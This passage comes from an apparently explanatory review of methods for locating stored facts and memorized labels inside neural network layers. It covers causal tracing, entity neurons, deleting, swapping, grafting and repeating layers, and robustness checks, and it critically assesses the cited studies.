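The choice of corruption made an even larger difference. Instead of adding noise, a researcher can swap the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", and see which restored activations change the answer from "Rome" back to "Paris". Zhang and Nanda built 145 such pairs of prompts. With five-layer windows, the effect of restoring activations had a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, but hardly any peak under swapping in the same model. Across window widths, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under swapping.

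They worry mainly that noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training, which could break mechanisms that have nothing to do with the fact. They found some evidence of this when they tested GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the name put 58% of their attention on the right name. After a swap, the heads behaved normally and attended to the other name. After noise, they put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that guide them brought back the full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

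Swapping the subject also tests for something narrower than adding noise does. The Colosseum is a famous European landmark too, so the corrupted run keeps that information, and restoring an activation can only add what distinguishes the two buildings. Noise removes both the shared and the distinguishing information. Some of the higher peak under noise could therefore be a real effect of MLPs that help the model recognize the subject as a landmark, rather than recall of the city.

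Swapping can give a sharper peak than noise. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as high as noise did, and on multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible because it keeps the prompt realistic. Noise is an option when no similar subject has the same number of tokens.

The choice of score can also change the result, including the token position where the effect appears. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of the MLP outputs over all layers and compared the last subject token with the tokens in the middle of the subject's name.

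| Corruption | Ratio of last to middle subject tokens, scored by probability | Same ratio, scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise corrupted the input and the logit difference measured the effect, the middle subject tokens had a larger total effect than the last one. The idea that recall happens mainly at the last subject token therefore depends partly on scoring by probability. The logit difference is preferable because, when corruption has pushed the right answer's probability close to zero, scoring by probability can hide components that work against that answer.

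### Results from other kinds of model

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) tried standard causal tracing on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and represents each image as 576 tokens. To hide the subject of a picture, the method has to add noise to all 576 tokens as well as to words such as "this building". With that much noise, restoring activations recovered nothing, even over a window of ten layers.

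They then kept the image but replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the model no longer needed the image to answer which city the building was in. Restoring a single layer was then enough to produce an effect, though three-layer windows gave more consistent results. The strongest MLP effects were in layers 1 to 4. In a text-only model with the same language backbone, they were in layers 4 to 7 and appeared only with windows of at least five layers. Questions that combined the image with a condition in the text, such as a film's release year, required windows of at least six layers.

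Basu and colleagues conclude that the image model uses less of its stored knowledge on simple questions, because a narrower window is enough. This inference is doubtful, since the necessary width also depends on how badly the corruption damages the run. The early location may also have another explanation. The Space Needle is still in the picture during the corrupted run, so restoring an early layer at "this building" may simply make the model use the picture again. In that case, the early layers would help interpret the phrase, and other layers could supply "Seattle".

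Text-only models also differ. Choe and colleagues traced 100 facts in each of several models. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a larger effect than restoring early attention outputs. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring the attention outputs had the larger effect, especially in the fourth layer. But when they held those attention outputs at their corrupted values, restoring the subject's vector still had nearly as much effect as before.

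Choe and colleagues decided that this second test had failed to suppress attention properly. They then set outputs to zero over five layers, which again pointed to early attention. Redundancy could explain the conflict just as well, since restoring a redundant component helps but blocking it does little harm. The zeroing test doesn't show which explanation is right, because it counted subject-related words among the model's top 50 predictions rather than measuring the probability of the right answer.

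Other recent results roughly fit the original picture better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* covers models that fill in masked words in any order, and reports an early MLP site and a late attention site in all four models it traces. It also uses windows, because restoring single sublayers had little effect. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) covers models whose MLP sublayers contain many separate networks, only a few of which process each token. In one model, Mixtral, the search picked layer 19, but layer 21 did slightly better on new facts (0.496 against 0.457). The paper therefore identifies a band of middle layers rather than a single layer.

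### Entity cells in the first six layers

The strongest recent evidence for a much earlier location comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026). In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they searched for entity cells, meaning single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the end of the name. After standardizing each neuron against 399 generic prompts, they ranked the neurons by

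$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation of activation}}$$

so that a high score requires a response that is both strong and steady across prompts. The highest-ranked neuron became the candidate cell for that entity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the candidate neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 well-known entities. To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers multiplied their activations by a negative number. With a factor of −3 for Barack Obama's neuron, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression was specific to the entity for 131 of the 200 neurons.

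A negative factor makes a neuron write the opposite of its usual output. The test therefore shows that the model is sensitive to that direction, but not that it would lose its knowledge of Obama if the neuron were only set to zero.

The researchers also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving that position an average entity vector, and switching on one cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's cell. They tried several strengths for each entity and used the best one, which probably inflates the result, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

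Many of the neurons seem to respond to the entity and not just its spelling. One neuron ranked first for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", and another ranked first for "Paris" in several scripts. But the published list gives one neuron for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and one for both Troy and Helen of Troy, so some neurons may respond mainly to the last word of a name.

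The results were much weaker outside the Qwen family. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 40 of the 200 cells passed the suppression test, and activating the cell worked for five of those. OLMo 7B did better, with 23 successes out of 37. The candidate cells in these other families tended to be deeper and more spread out.

An early entity cell and a middle-layer fact can both exist, because recognizing a landmark and recalling its city are separate steps. In the invented model from the beginning, layers 0 to 2 assemble the vector for the Eiffel Tower, and layer 6 responds to it by adding "Paris". Reversing a neuron in layer 2 would destroy the answer even though no weight in that layer connects the tower to Paris. The ranking also favors neurons that respond to the entity's identity. The attribute comes before the name in every prompt, so the activation of a neuron that responds to only one attribute would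 vary across prompts, and the neuron would score low.

Yona and colleagues similarly interpret the cells as access points to factual circuits spread over the rest of the model. The GPT-2 XL experiment that held MLP outputs at their corrupted values supports this order of events, since a clean vector from a low layer helped little unless the later MLPs could respond to it. Early attention could also contribute by combining "Barack" and "Obama" before an MLP neuron responds to the person they name. But these results come from different models, and the steps may not happen at the same depths in each.

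Niu and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment that could test this order within one model. They first restored the activations for a chart's legend in an early layer, which recovered 91% of the original preference in one vision-language model and 97% in the other. They then reset the words naming the data series to their corrupted values in a deeper layer, and recovery fell to 70% and 54%. Resetting other positions made little or no difference, so the legend's early activations must have worked partly through the later activations for the series names.

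The equivalent test in Qwen2.5-7B would be to switch on the Obama cell in layer 2 while holding the middle MLP outputs at the values they have when the cell is off. If the model could no longer name Obama's wife, the cell would depend on those MLPs to supply the fact. If it still could, the middle MLPs would not be necessary for that answer.

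## Removing, swapping, retraining and repeating layers

Activation patching overwrites what a model computes without changing its weights. Researchers can also change the layers themselves by deleting a layer, swapping it for the same layer from another version of the model, retraining it, or running it twice.

### Deleting one layer: mathematics against trivia

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, deleted each layer in turn from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by setting all its weights to zero, so that it added nothing to the residual stream. They then tested the model on two sets of math problems and on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which it had to answer from memory.

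A few deletions sharply reduced accuracy on mathematics. Removing layer 23 of Qwen's 28 layers, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama's 32, reduced it by 60–80% of its original value. On TriviaQA, the worst deletion reduced accuracy by only 10–30%, depending on the version of the model. This comparison excludes layer 1 in Qwen and the first two layers in Llama, because deleting any one of them left the model unable to write coherent text.

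The same layers stood out in the base models and in versions with three kinds of further training. The peaks are therefore unlikely to be noise, although related versions of a model are not independent tests. Deleting sublayers separately showed that almost all the damage in Llama's layer 18 came from losing the MLP sublayer, while both sublayers mattered in Qwen's layer 23.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning depends on specific layers and that factual recall has no critical layers. There are two problems with inferring from this that facts are spread thinly over the whole model.

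First, the two tasks differ in length as well as content. The models wrote out their math solutions step by step, and one wrong step can ruin the result. A trivia answer counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response. Suppose that deleting a layer raises the chance of an error at each step from 1% to 5%. Accuracy would then fall from 82% to 36% on a 20-step problem, but only from 99% to 95% on a one-step question.

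A published example fits this explanation. The question was how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen set up the problem correctly, but calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300 and then made another error in the division. It still divided by 60, so it had not lost the fact that an hour has 60 minutes.

Compounding errors can exaggerate the gap between mathematics and trivia, but they can't explain why deleting layer 23 does more harm than deleting most other layers. One-step arithmetic questions with short answers would make a fairer comparison with TriviaQA.

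### Three explanations for a flat profile

The second problem would remain even if the tasks were perfectly matched. A layer profile for TriviaQA averages over 1,000 questions, and at least three arrangements of the facts could make it flat:

- Many layers each contribute a little to every fact.
- Each fact depends on a single layer, but different facts depend on different layers. Deleting any one of 28 layers would then lose about 3.6% of the facts.
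- Two layers each hold a full copy of a fact, and either copy is enough. Deleting one layer would then lose nothing.

Accuracy after single deletions can't distinguish these arrangements, but other measurements can. The table uses the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer.

| Arrangement | Margin of one fact when a layer goes | Questions that fail | Effect of deleting two layers together |
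|---|---|---|---|
| Many small contributions | Falls a little for many different layers | Mostly those with a small margin to begin with, whichever layer goes | Equal to the sum of the single effects or larger, depending on how many facts have small margins |
| One layer per fact | Collapses for one layer and stays the same for the rest | Different questions for each layer | Equal to the sum |
| Two full copies | Stays the same for every layer | None | Larger than the sum when the pair contains both copies |

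Deleting a layer also gives the later layers unfamiliar input. This could cause some of the 10–30% loss, and it would happen in all three arrangements.

Nepal and colleagues report accuracy after single deletions and leave interactions between layers to future work, so their results don't favor any of the three. Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers for most facts, which is better evidence of redundancy. But those sets usually contained several layers, so real facts may depend on groups of layers that can partly substitute for each other.

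To find out, a researcher could delete pairs of four-layer cells, as in the earlier design for overlapping ranges, and record the margin for every question. Nepal and colleagues used 1,000 questions per model, which would be enough to see whether the same questions fail each time.

### Retraining a layer on clean data

With ordinary facts, it is hard to know what a layer learned and when. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training image classifiers on data in which 10% of the images had a random wrong label. A classifier that labels a training picture of a cat "truck" has probably memorized that picture, because nothing in the picture would lead a good classifier to that answer.

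Earlier studies had placed this kind of memorization in the last few layers. Maini and colleagues first tested the idea by rewinding, which means replacing one layer's weights with a copy saved earlier in training. In one experiment, the network reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels until the 30th pass through the data. Yet rewinding a single layer to before that pass often left the network's memory of those labels intact, even when the layer was near the output. The layers that did matter were also important for correctly labeled images, so rewinding couldn't separate a layer's role in memorization from its general usefulness.

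They therefore added a retraining test:

1. Train the network until it reproduces nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones.
2. Reset one layer to its initial random weights and freeze all the others.
3. Train the reset layer on correctly labeled images only.
4. Test the network on the mislabeled images, which the new layer has never seen.

For most layers, the network again gave nearly all of the wrong labels. The new layer could not have learned them, so the frozen layers must contain enough information to produce them. The original layer was therefore redundant for memorization.

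If the wrong labels don't return, the original layer may have stored them, or the new layer may have settled on weights that suit the clean images but don't work with the memory in the other layers. Maini and colleagues saw the latter in a network trained on handwritten digits. While they retrained its fifth layer, accuracy on the mislabeled images rose above 70% and then fell, ending below 10%. They kept the other layers frozen, so those layers still contained the information at the end. Someone who looked only at the final score could have wrongly concluded that the fifth layer had stored the labels.

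A redundant layer can still hold information. If two layers each held a full copy of the wrong labels, each would count as redundant in the retraining test.

Maini and colleagues also searched for the fewest neurons (or channels, in convolutional layers) they had to switch off to change the network's answer for an image. They had to switch off 5.1 on average for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones. The neurons for a mislabeled image were scattered over several layers. The network's memory of such an image can therefore be concentrated in a few neurons even though no layer range contains it.

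Training can also control where a network stores memorized examples. In another experiment, the researchers reserved some neurons in each layer and activated them only for particular training images. Switching off the reserved neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabeled images from 99.3% to 3.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy on the clean training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, partly because some of those images were unusual enough that the network had memorized them too.

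### Swapping one layer, then many

Dankers and Titov applied the approach to language in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024). They fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or whether one sentence follows from another. They changed 15% of the training labels and trained each model until it had memorized nearly all the changed labels.

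They used retraining, but reset layers to their weights from before fine-tuning instead of to random ones. They also used layer swapping, which needs a twin of the model trained on the same examples in the same order, but with the original labels in place of the wrong ones. Replacing part of the model with the same part of the twin shows whether the model's remaining layers are enough to produce the wrong labels.

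Dankers and Titov changed every run of 1 to 12 consecutive layers. They measured the memorization error, the share of mislabeled examples that no longer get their wrong label, and scaled it so that changing all 12 layers gives 1. In the swapping experiments, the average error on clean examples was 0.3%, so the models with swapped layers still worked.

Changing one layer did little. In most combinations of model and task, the memorization error stayed below 15% even for the layer with the largest effect. In OPT, one of the four models, completely removing the memorized labels required changing 7 to 10 layers in the two tasks the researchers examined closely.

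The single-layer figure alone is consistent with each wrong label depending on just one of the 12 layers, with the labels divided evenly among them. In that case, changing one layer would remove about 8% of the wrong labels, changing seven would remove 58%, and changing ten would remove 83%. But changing runs of 7 to 10 layers removed all of them, so many labels must depend on more than one layer.

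The labels also can't depend on every layer working together, because changing any one layer would then make the model forget them all. The results fit a redundant arrangement better, where the remaining layers can make up for the loss of one layer but not of many. Dankers and Titov describe a gradual process in which many layers together push a mislabeled example towards its wrong class.

They checked their methods by forcing memorization into known layers. Training on the task with wrong labels could change only two layers (1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12), while training on a different task changed the whole model. Swapping and retraining almost always identified the right layers, while probes and gradients ranked a correct layer first only a little more than 60% of the time. But this test favors methods that change whole layers, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to ordinary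 training.

### Why early layers can seem to store more

The bottom layers had the larger effect overall. Replacing the bottom six layers kept the mislabeled examples from moving to their wrong class in every task, while replacing the top six did so in only a few tasks.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the bottom half stores more. Dankers and Titov suggest that an early change works better because it comes before the vector for a mislabeled example has moved far from its original class. Even if two layers move the vector equally far, changing the earlier one could have more effect because it also changes the input to every later layer.

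Their scores for individual layers also reflect the effects of other layers, because each score averages over runs of every length that include the layer. Suppose that only layer 1 mattered, so that changing it released every wrong label and changing the others released none. Layer 1 would score 1, but layer 2 would score 0.5 and layer 6 about 0.22, because some of the runs that include them also include layer 1. The centres of gravity that Dankers and Titov calculate from these scores lie close to the middle of the stack, as they would for any nearly flat profile.

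A single model can memorize in different layers depending on the task. The order of the tasks, from earliest to latest memorization, is more reliable than their exact positions, and it agreed well between models (an average rank correlation of 0.85 for retraining). Memorization relied most on early layers in tasks that test language understanding, and it tended to happen later in tasks where the model did better on new examples.

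Memorized labels are also an imperfect proxy for facts. Many of these tasks have only two labels, so a model that forgets a memorized label falls back on the class that the text suggests. It has no such default when it forgets a fact such as a landmark's location.

A researcher learns little from swapping layers between two versions of a model that barely differ. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) swapped blocks of layers between a base model, OLMo2-13B, and its instruction-tuned version, then scored the result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy fell by 0.001 when they replaced the first fifth of the layers and by 0.002 when they replaced the last fifth, and it rose by 0.003 when they replaced middle layers.

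Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a consistent pattern of middle layers being easier to swap, and report the same trend for other models and datasets. But a change of 0.003 is three questions in a thousand, and they attribute the small change to how similar the models are. Both versions presumably store most of the same academic facts, so a block could contain many of those facts and still be interchangeable with its counterpart.

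### Inserting new weights at one token

A better comparison uses a fact that only one version of the model has learned. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* does this and also avoids a weakness of activation patching.

Suppose a researcher copies the last-token vector after layer 20 from a fine-tuned model into the original, and the original then outputs the new fact. The fact may have come from layer 20 or any layer below it. Patching also overwrites what the original model had computed at that point. Grafting instead keeps the residual stream as it is and changes the weights that process it.

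The model handles one token at a time. For each weight matrix $c$ and token position $t$, the researcher chooses a switch $\gamma_c(t)$:

$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

The model saves each token's keys and values, so it can process a later token with the original weights and still attend to information that the fine-tuned weights produced.

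In the main experiment, four small models were trained on 1,000 invented films with real actors. For instance, one record pairs Sarah Alexander with Annette O'Toole, so the prompt "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with" should produce "Annette". An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the five tokens the model ranked most likely.

| Positions that use the fine-tuned weights | Result |
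|---|---|
| First actor's name only | Partial recovery, apparently strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token only | 53% accuracy in Gemma 1.1 2B, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Both | Close to the fully fine-tuned model |
| Everywhere except these two | Near zero, like the original model |

The first row shows enrichment, where the new weights add the co-star to the vector at the actor's name and the original weights at later tokens can extract it. The second row shows recall, where the new weights at the last token can supply the co-star even though the vector at the actor's name comes from the original weights and contains nothing about the new film.

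That either pathway was sometimes enough doesn't show that the fact was stored twice. Grafting at one position inserts the weights of every layer there, and the same MLP matrices process both the actor's name and the last token, so a single changed layer could in principle serve both pathways.

To narrow down the recall pathway, the researchers used the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A starred with B" usually fails to learn "B starred with A". They trained one model on a single direction, so that it learned the sentence format but not the answers they would test. They trained a second model on both directions, then inserted parts of it into the first at the last token.

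Inserting only the MLP sublayers and the matrices that write attention's output to the residual stream, both from the last quarter of the layers, recovered most of the accuracy in Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B. With the MLP sublayers alone, accuracy was 29% lower in Gemma and 41% lower in Llama.

The last quarter of this Llama model is four layers, far above the early and middle MLP sublayers that causal tracing usually highlights. But researchers mostly used causal tracing to look for recall at the subject, while this experiment changed weights at the last token. The models in this experiment had also just learned the facts from a narrow set of sentence templates.

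Each pathway was weaker on its own when the training was gentler or the data more natural. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, plus rewritten versions, the model still came close to its full accuracy only with both positions. An ordinary fact appears in many contexts during pretraining, and a model may store it differently from one learned in fine-tuning.

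### Running the same layers twice

Repeating layers is the reverse of deleting them. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes a scan of Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model, that repeated every possible block of consecutive layers. To repeat layers $i$ to $j-1$, the model runs layers 0 to $j-1$, jumps back to layer $i$, and continues to the end. A model with $N$ layers has $N(N+1)/2$ such blocks, or 3,240 for Qwen2-72B.

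Ng scored each version on 16 arithmetic questions, such as finding the cube root of a large number, which the model had to answer without showing its work. The other test used scenarios from EQ-Bench, in which the model rates how strongly a person would feel certain emotions. The best-scoring version repeated the seven layers from 45 to 51. Ng then repeated the same layers in a fine-tuned version of the model, and the result took first place on a public leaderboard.

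The table converts the relative changes that Ng reports into scores.

| Benchmark | Without the repeat | With the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 20.1 | 23.7 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.6 | 80.0 |
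| Average | 43.6 | 44.8 |

Picking the best of more than 3,000 versions on so few questions would normally exaggerate how good that version is. But Ng didn't use any of the leaderboard's benchmarks to choose the block, so this selection can't explain the leaderboard gains. The gains are modest, averaging about one point, and come mostly from reasoning tasks.

### What the heatmaps show

Ng plots the whole scan as a heatmap, with the end of the block on the horizontal axis, its start on the vertical axis and the change in score as a color. Versions that repeat a single layer lie along the diagonal, and longer blocks lie further from it.

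Repeating most blocks that end before about layer 60 improves arithmetic, wherever they start. Repeating only the first few layers makes it worse, as does including almost any of the last 20. For the emotion questions, the best results come from a much narrower range of blocks, which start around layer 45 and end near layer 55.

Ng concludes that the middle layers form circuits that work only as complete units. In Qwen2-72B, repeating a single middle layer almost always lowered the scores. In GLM-4.7, repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the block ended between about layers 43 and 46.

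But as with overlapping windows, a whole colored patch could come from one helpful layer that all its blocks share.

Something similar seems to happen in Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model that Ng scanned for *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026). He retested the most promising versions on larger sets of 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotion scenarios.

| Layers repeated | Arithmetic gain | Emotion gain |
|---|---|---|
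| 33 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

Layer 33 alone provides 94% of the emotion gain of the eight-layer block that contains it. Ng still sees a small circuit around layers 30 to 34, but these results don't fit the claim that a circuit has to run as a whole.

They also suggest that the original scans used too few questions to draw fine boundaries. Ng had already repeated layer 33 on the small question sets, in a sweep that repeated one layer at a time. No layer in that sweep raised the emotion score by more than 0.013, so the gain from repeating layer 33 was at least seven times as large on the bigger set.

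Another explanation for the heatmaps is that middle layers tolerate repetition better. A layer can run again without harm if its output resembles its normal input. Ng found some support for this by comparing the vectors for a fact and a poem, each in English and Chinese. From about layer 10 to layer 50, the vectors depended more on content than on language, while the first and last layers were more language-specific. Four sentences are a small sample, but the idea explains, without assuming any circuits, why repeating layers near either end does harm.

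Where repetition helps most also depends on what is repeated. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) duplicated only attention sublayers and found that repeating the initial ones once or twice often improved performance.

These gains don't show where knowledge is stored. The second pass uses the same weights as the first, so it can't add a fact the model didn't have. If a model answers a factual question correctly only after layers are repeated, the extra pass must have helped it retrieve or use knowledge it already had.

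In the invented model from the beginning, repeating layer 6 writes a second unit of "Paris" at "Tower", which doubles the signal that reaches the last token. Repeating layer 18 also doubles that signal, because the layer copies "Paris" to the last token twice, even though it stores no facts. Repeating layer 11, which holds the backup copy, changes nothing because "Paris" is already in the residual stream.

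## Checking a location before relying on it

A claim such as "layers 11 to 20 hold this information" depends on where the researcher drew the edges of the layer range, which prompts they used and how they measured the effect. The five checks below can show whether the claim still holds when those choices change. They are ordered roughly from least to most work, since moving an edge may only require recalculation, while trying a second method requires a new experiment.

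### Move the cut-points

Moving the boundaries of the layer ranges shows whether a conclusion depends on where they were drawn. In an earlier example, shifting a boundary by one layer changed a fact from 70% low-layer to 80% middle-layer.

A researcher can test a claim about layers 11 to 20 by moving each end of the range by up to two layers in either direction, which gives 25 versions. If effects were measured one layer at a time, the researcher only needs to sum the existing measurements over each version. An intervention on the whole range needs a new run for each version, but four extra runs (13–18, 9–22, 9–18 and 13–22) cover the extremes.

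Checking a result at several window widths can confirm its direction but not its size. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) studied models that fail on math problems containing typos and similar errors. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on five layers at a time to repair the damage. In Phi-3.5, a 32-layer model, adapters in the middle layers instead lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. Adapters spanning three and seven layers also lowered it, by 2.8 and 7.8 points respectively.

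### Compare with other ranges of the same width

Intervening on any ten layers may have a large effect, so a researcher needs to compare a chosen range with others of the same width. A 28-layer model has only 19 windows of ten consecutive layers, so it is usually possible to test them all instead of sampling at random. A window picked at random would have the largest effect one time in 19, or 5.3%, so if the chosen window has the largest effect, the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

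*StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the widths need to match. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with an instruction to pick either the right option or the wrong ones. Each prompt ended with an extra, untrained token. The vectors at that token differed most between the two instructions in layers 11 to 20, so the researchers swapped them between prompts in those layers. They also tried three other windows.

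| Layers swapped | Width | Average change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 3 | 1.634 |
| 13–15 | 3 | 1.000 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 1.487 |
| 25–28 | 4 | 1.636 |

The last column gives the KL divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. Gao and colleagues prefer layers 11–20 because swapping them changes the prediction substantially, with fewer extreme cases than the windows near the ends. But the windows are 3, 4 and 10 layers wide, so the table can't show whether layers 11–20 stand out from other ten-layer windows. The result for layers 25–28 is also uninformative. Layer 28 is the last layer (the paper counts from 1), so swapping its output at the final token produces the other prompt's next-token prediction.

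What the researcher inserts needs a control too. Labiosa and colleagues used activation patching to restore clean vectors in runs with typos, and counted how many failed answers became correct. They also inserted random vectors, which gives a floor, and restored every layer at once, which gives a ceiling. In Qwen2.5-14B, random vectors repaired 20.5% of the failures, perhaps because some were so borderline that almost any change could tip the answer back. The ceiling was 85.0%. Restoring one layer in the early third repaired 73.1%, which is 82% of the way from floor to ceiling:

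$$\frac{73.1 - 20.5}{85.0 - 20.5} = 0.82$$

The same calculation gives 78% for the middle third and 34% for the late third.

If the ceiling is low, meaning that restoring everything doesn't bring the answer back, something other than the choice of layer is going wrong. Labiosa and colleagues required a ceiling of at least 80% before treating a profile as confirmed. Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B met this threshold, but Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did not.

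### Choose the range on one data set and test it on another

Picking the layer with the largest measured effect exaggerates that effect. If all 32 layers of a model matter equally and each measurement has an independent error of one point, the best layer will look about two points better than average, and the advantage will disappear on new prompts.

Gao and colleagues guarded against this by choosing layers 11–20 using 50 training examples and keeping those layers for the test questions. They also chose the layers by how well the vectors separated the two instructions, rather than by how much a swap improved accuracy.

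A researcher who has already looked at all the data can still rerun the experiment with the layer range fixed. Yan, Yang and Zhong did this in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), using six-layer transformers trained on invented sequences. In one experiment, the sequences were rolls of biased dice, and the model had to infer from earlier rolls which die was in use. They suppressed the directions that identify a die the model knew well and measured how much of the benefit of earlier rolls the model lost. Because they had picked the layers partly by looking at the results of such interventions, they repeated the experiment on new data, with the layers fixed and three new random seeds.

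| Sequences | Layers | Loss of benefit, original | Loss of benefit, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 1–4 | 211% | 177% |
| Markov chains (each symbol depends on the one before) | 2–4 | 132% | 130% |

A loss above 100% means the model did worse than if it had seen no earlier symbols. Selection could explain the smaller effect for dice, but so could the new seeds. Either way, the main conclusion holds. Because the rerun kept the old layers, it doesn't show that someone starting from scratch would choose the same ones.

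Predicting a location in advance is a harder test. Labiosa and colleagues found two properties, one of a layer's weights and one of its gradients, that correlated with where adapters worked best in three models, with magnitudes between 0.54 and 0.75. Before running the experiment, they used these properties to predict that layers 8 to 11 would be the best place for an adapter in Qwen2.5-7B. Those layers turned out to be the worst place, with a loss of 7.8 points. Without the advance prediction, researchers could easily have adopted the correlations as a rule for choosing layers.

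### Resample the examples

Resampling shows whether the location depends on a few unusual prompts. The standard version is the bootstrap. A researcher with 1,000 prompts draws 1,000 at random from that set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the layer profile. They do this hundreds of times and compare the profiles.

Gao and colleagues drew 500 such samples from 1,000 examples. They scored each layer in two ways, by comparing the vectors for the two instructions along a random direction and along the direction between their averages. These layers had the highest average scores:

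| Direction | Top ten layers, highest first |
|---|---|
| Random | 19, 16, 14, 20, 18, 12, 13, 9, 11, 17 |
| Between the averages | 12, 14, 11, 18, 19, 16, 13, 20, 15, 17 |

All but one of the 20 entries in the two lists lie between layers 11 and 20, so the region is stable, but the order within it is not. For the nine layers that appear in both lists, the rank correlation is only 0.17. On the second score, the top layer is 0.095 above the tenth, while the 95% confidence intervals are 0.15 to 0.21 wide. This evidence is far too weak to support a claim that layer 12 matters most.

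Error bars on individual layers don't show that the scores of neighboring layers tend to rise and fall together from one sample to the next. A researcher can also report how often each layer scored highest and how often the selection rule chose the same edges for the layer range.

Resampling can't reveal a flaw that every example shares. When Gao and colleagues shuffled the instruction labels ten times, the peak in the middle layers disappeared, so the analysis itself probably didn't create it. But as with Nabi's prompts, neither test would detect a difference due only to wording.

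### Repeat with a second method

A second method can reveal that a location is only an artifact of the first method. Both methods should address the same question, because otherwise their results may differ without either being wrong.

In Phi-3.5, for instance, restoring a clean vector repaired the most answers at layers 1 to 8. Labiosa and colleagues also measured how far typos moved the vectors at each layer, and compared problems the model then got wrong with those it still got right. The two groups barely differed up to layer 14 for most kinds of error, and differed most at layers 28 to 32 (counting the embedding as layer 0). The two methods therefore disagree about whether the low or high layers matter most.

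Both results can be right, because restoring an early layer stops the error before it spreads, while the difference between failures and successes may become clear only after the error has spread. An early patch that covers the whole prompt has another advantage when the model writes a long solution, because a late patch leaves noisy vectors in the layers below it, and every new token attends to the prompt in those layers too.

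Labiosa and colleagues also report that restoration tended to help least at the layers where typos moved the vectors most, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.88 in the two models that passed the ceiling test. This evidence is weaker than it looks because neighboring layers give similar values. After correcting for that, the researchers estimate that each profile contains only about three to five independent observations. In Llama 3 8B, the movement grows with depth while the benefit of restoration fades, and any two such trends would have a strong negative correlation.

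Disagreement is a bigger problem when two methods are meant to find the same thing, such as the layers that recall a fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares the layer profiles from three localization techniques, then relates them to how well edits succeed in a four-layer window as it moves from lower to higher layers. The editing test used different facts, so the comparison covers only the overall shape of the profiles. One technique averages the absolute value of each layer's attribution score (its estimated contribution to the answer) so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel. But noise doesn't cancel either, so even an irrelevant layer can get a positive score.

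### Tests with a known answer

Two methods can agree and both be wrong. For example, if both overrate layers with large vectors, they will point to the same layers whether or not the fact is stored there. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore call it circular to treat the weights that one attribution method picks out as the true location and grade other methods against them, which measures only how well the methods agree.

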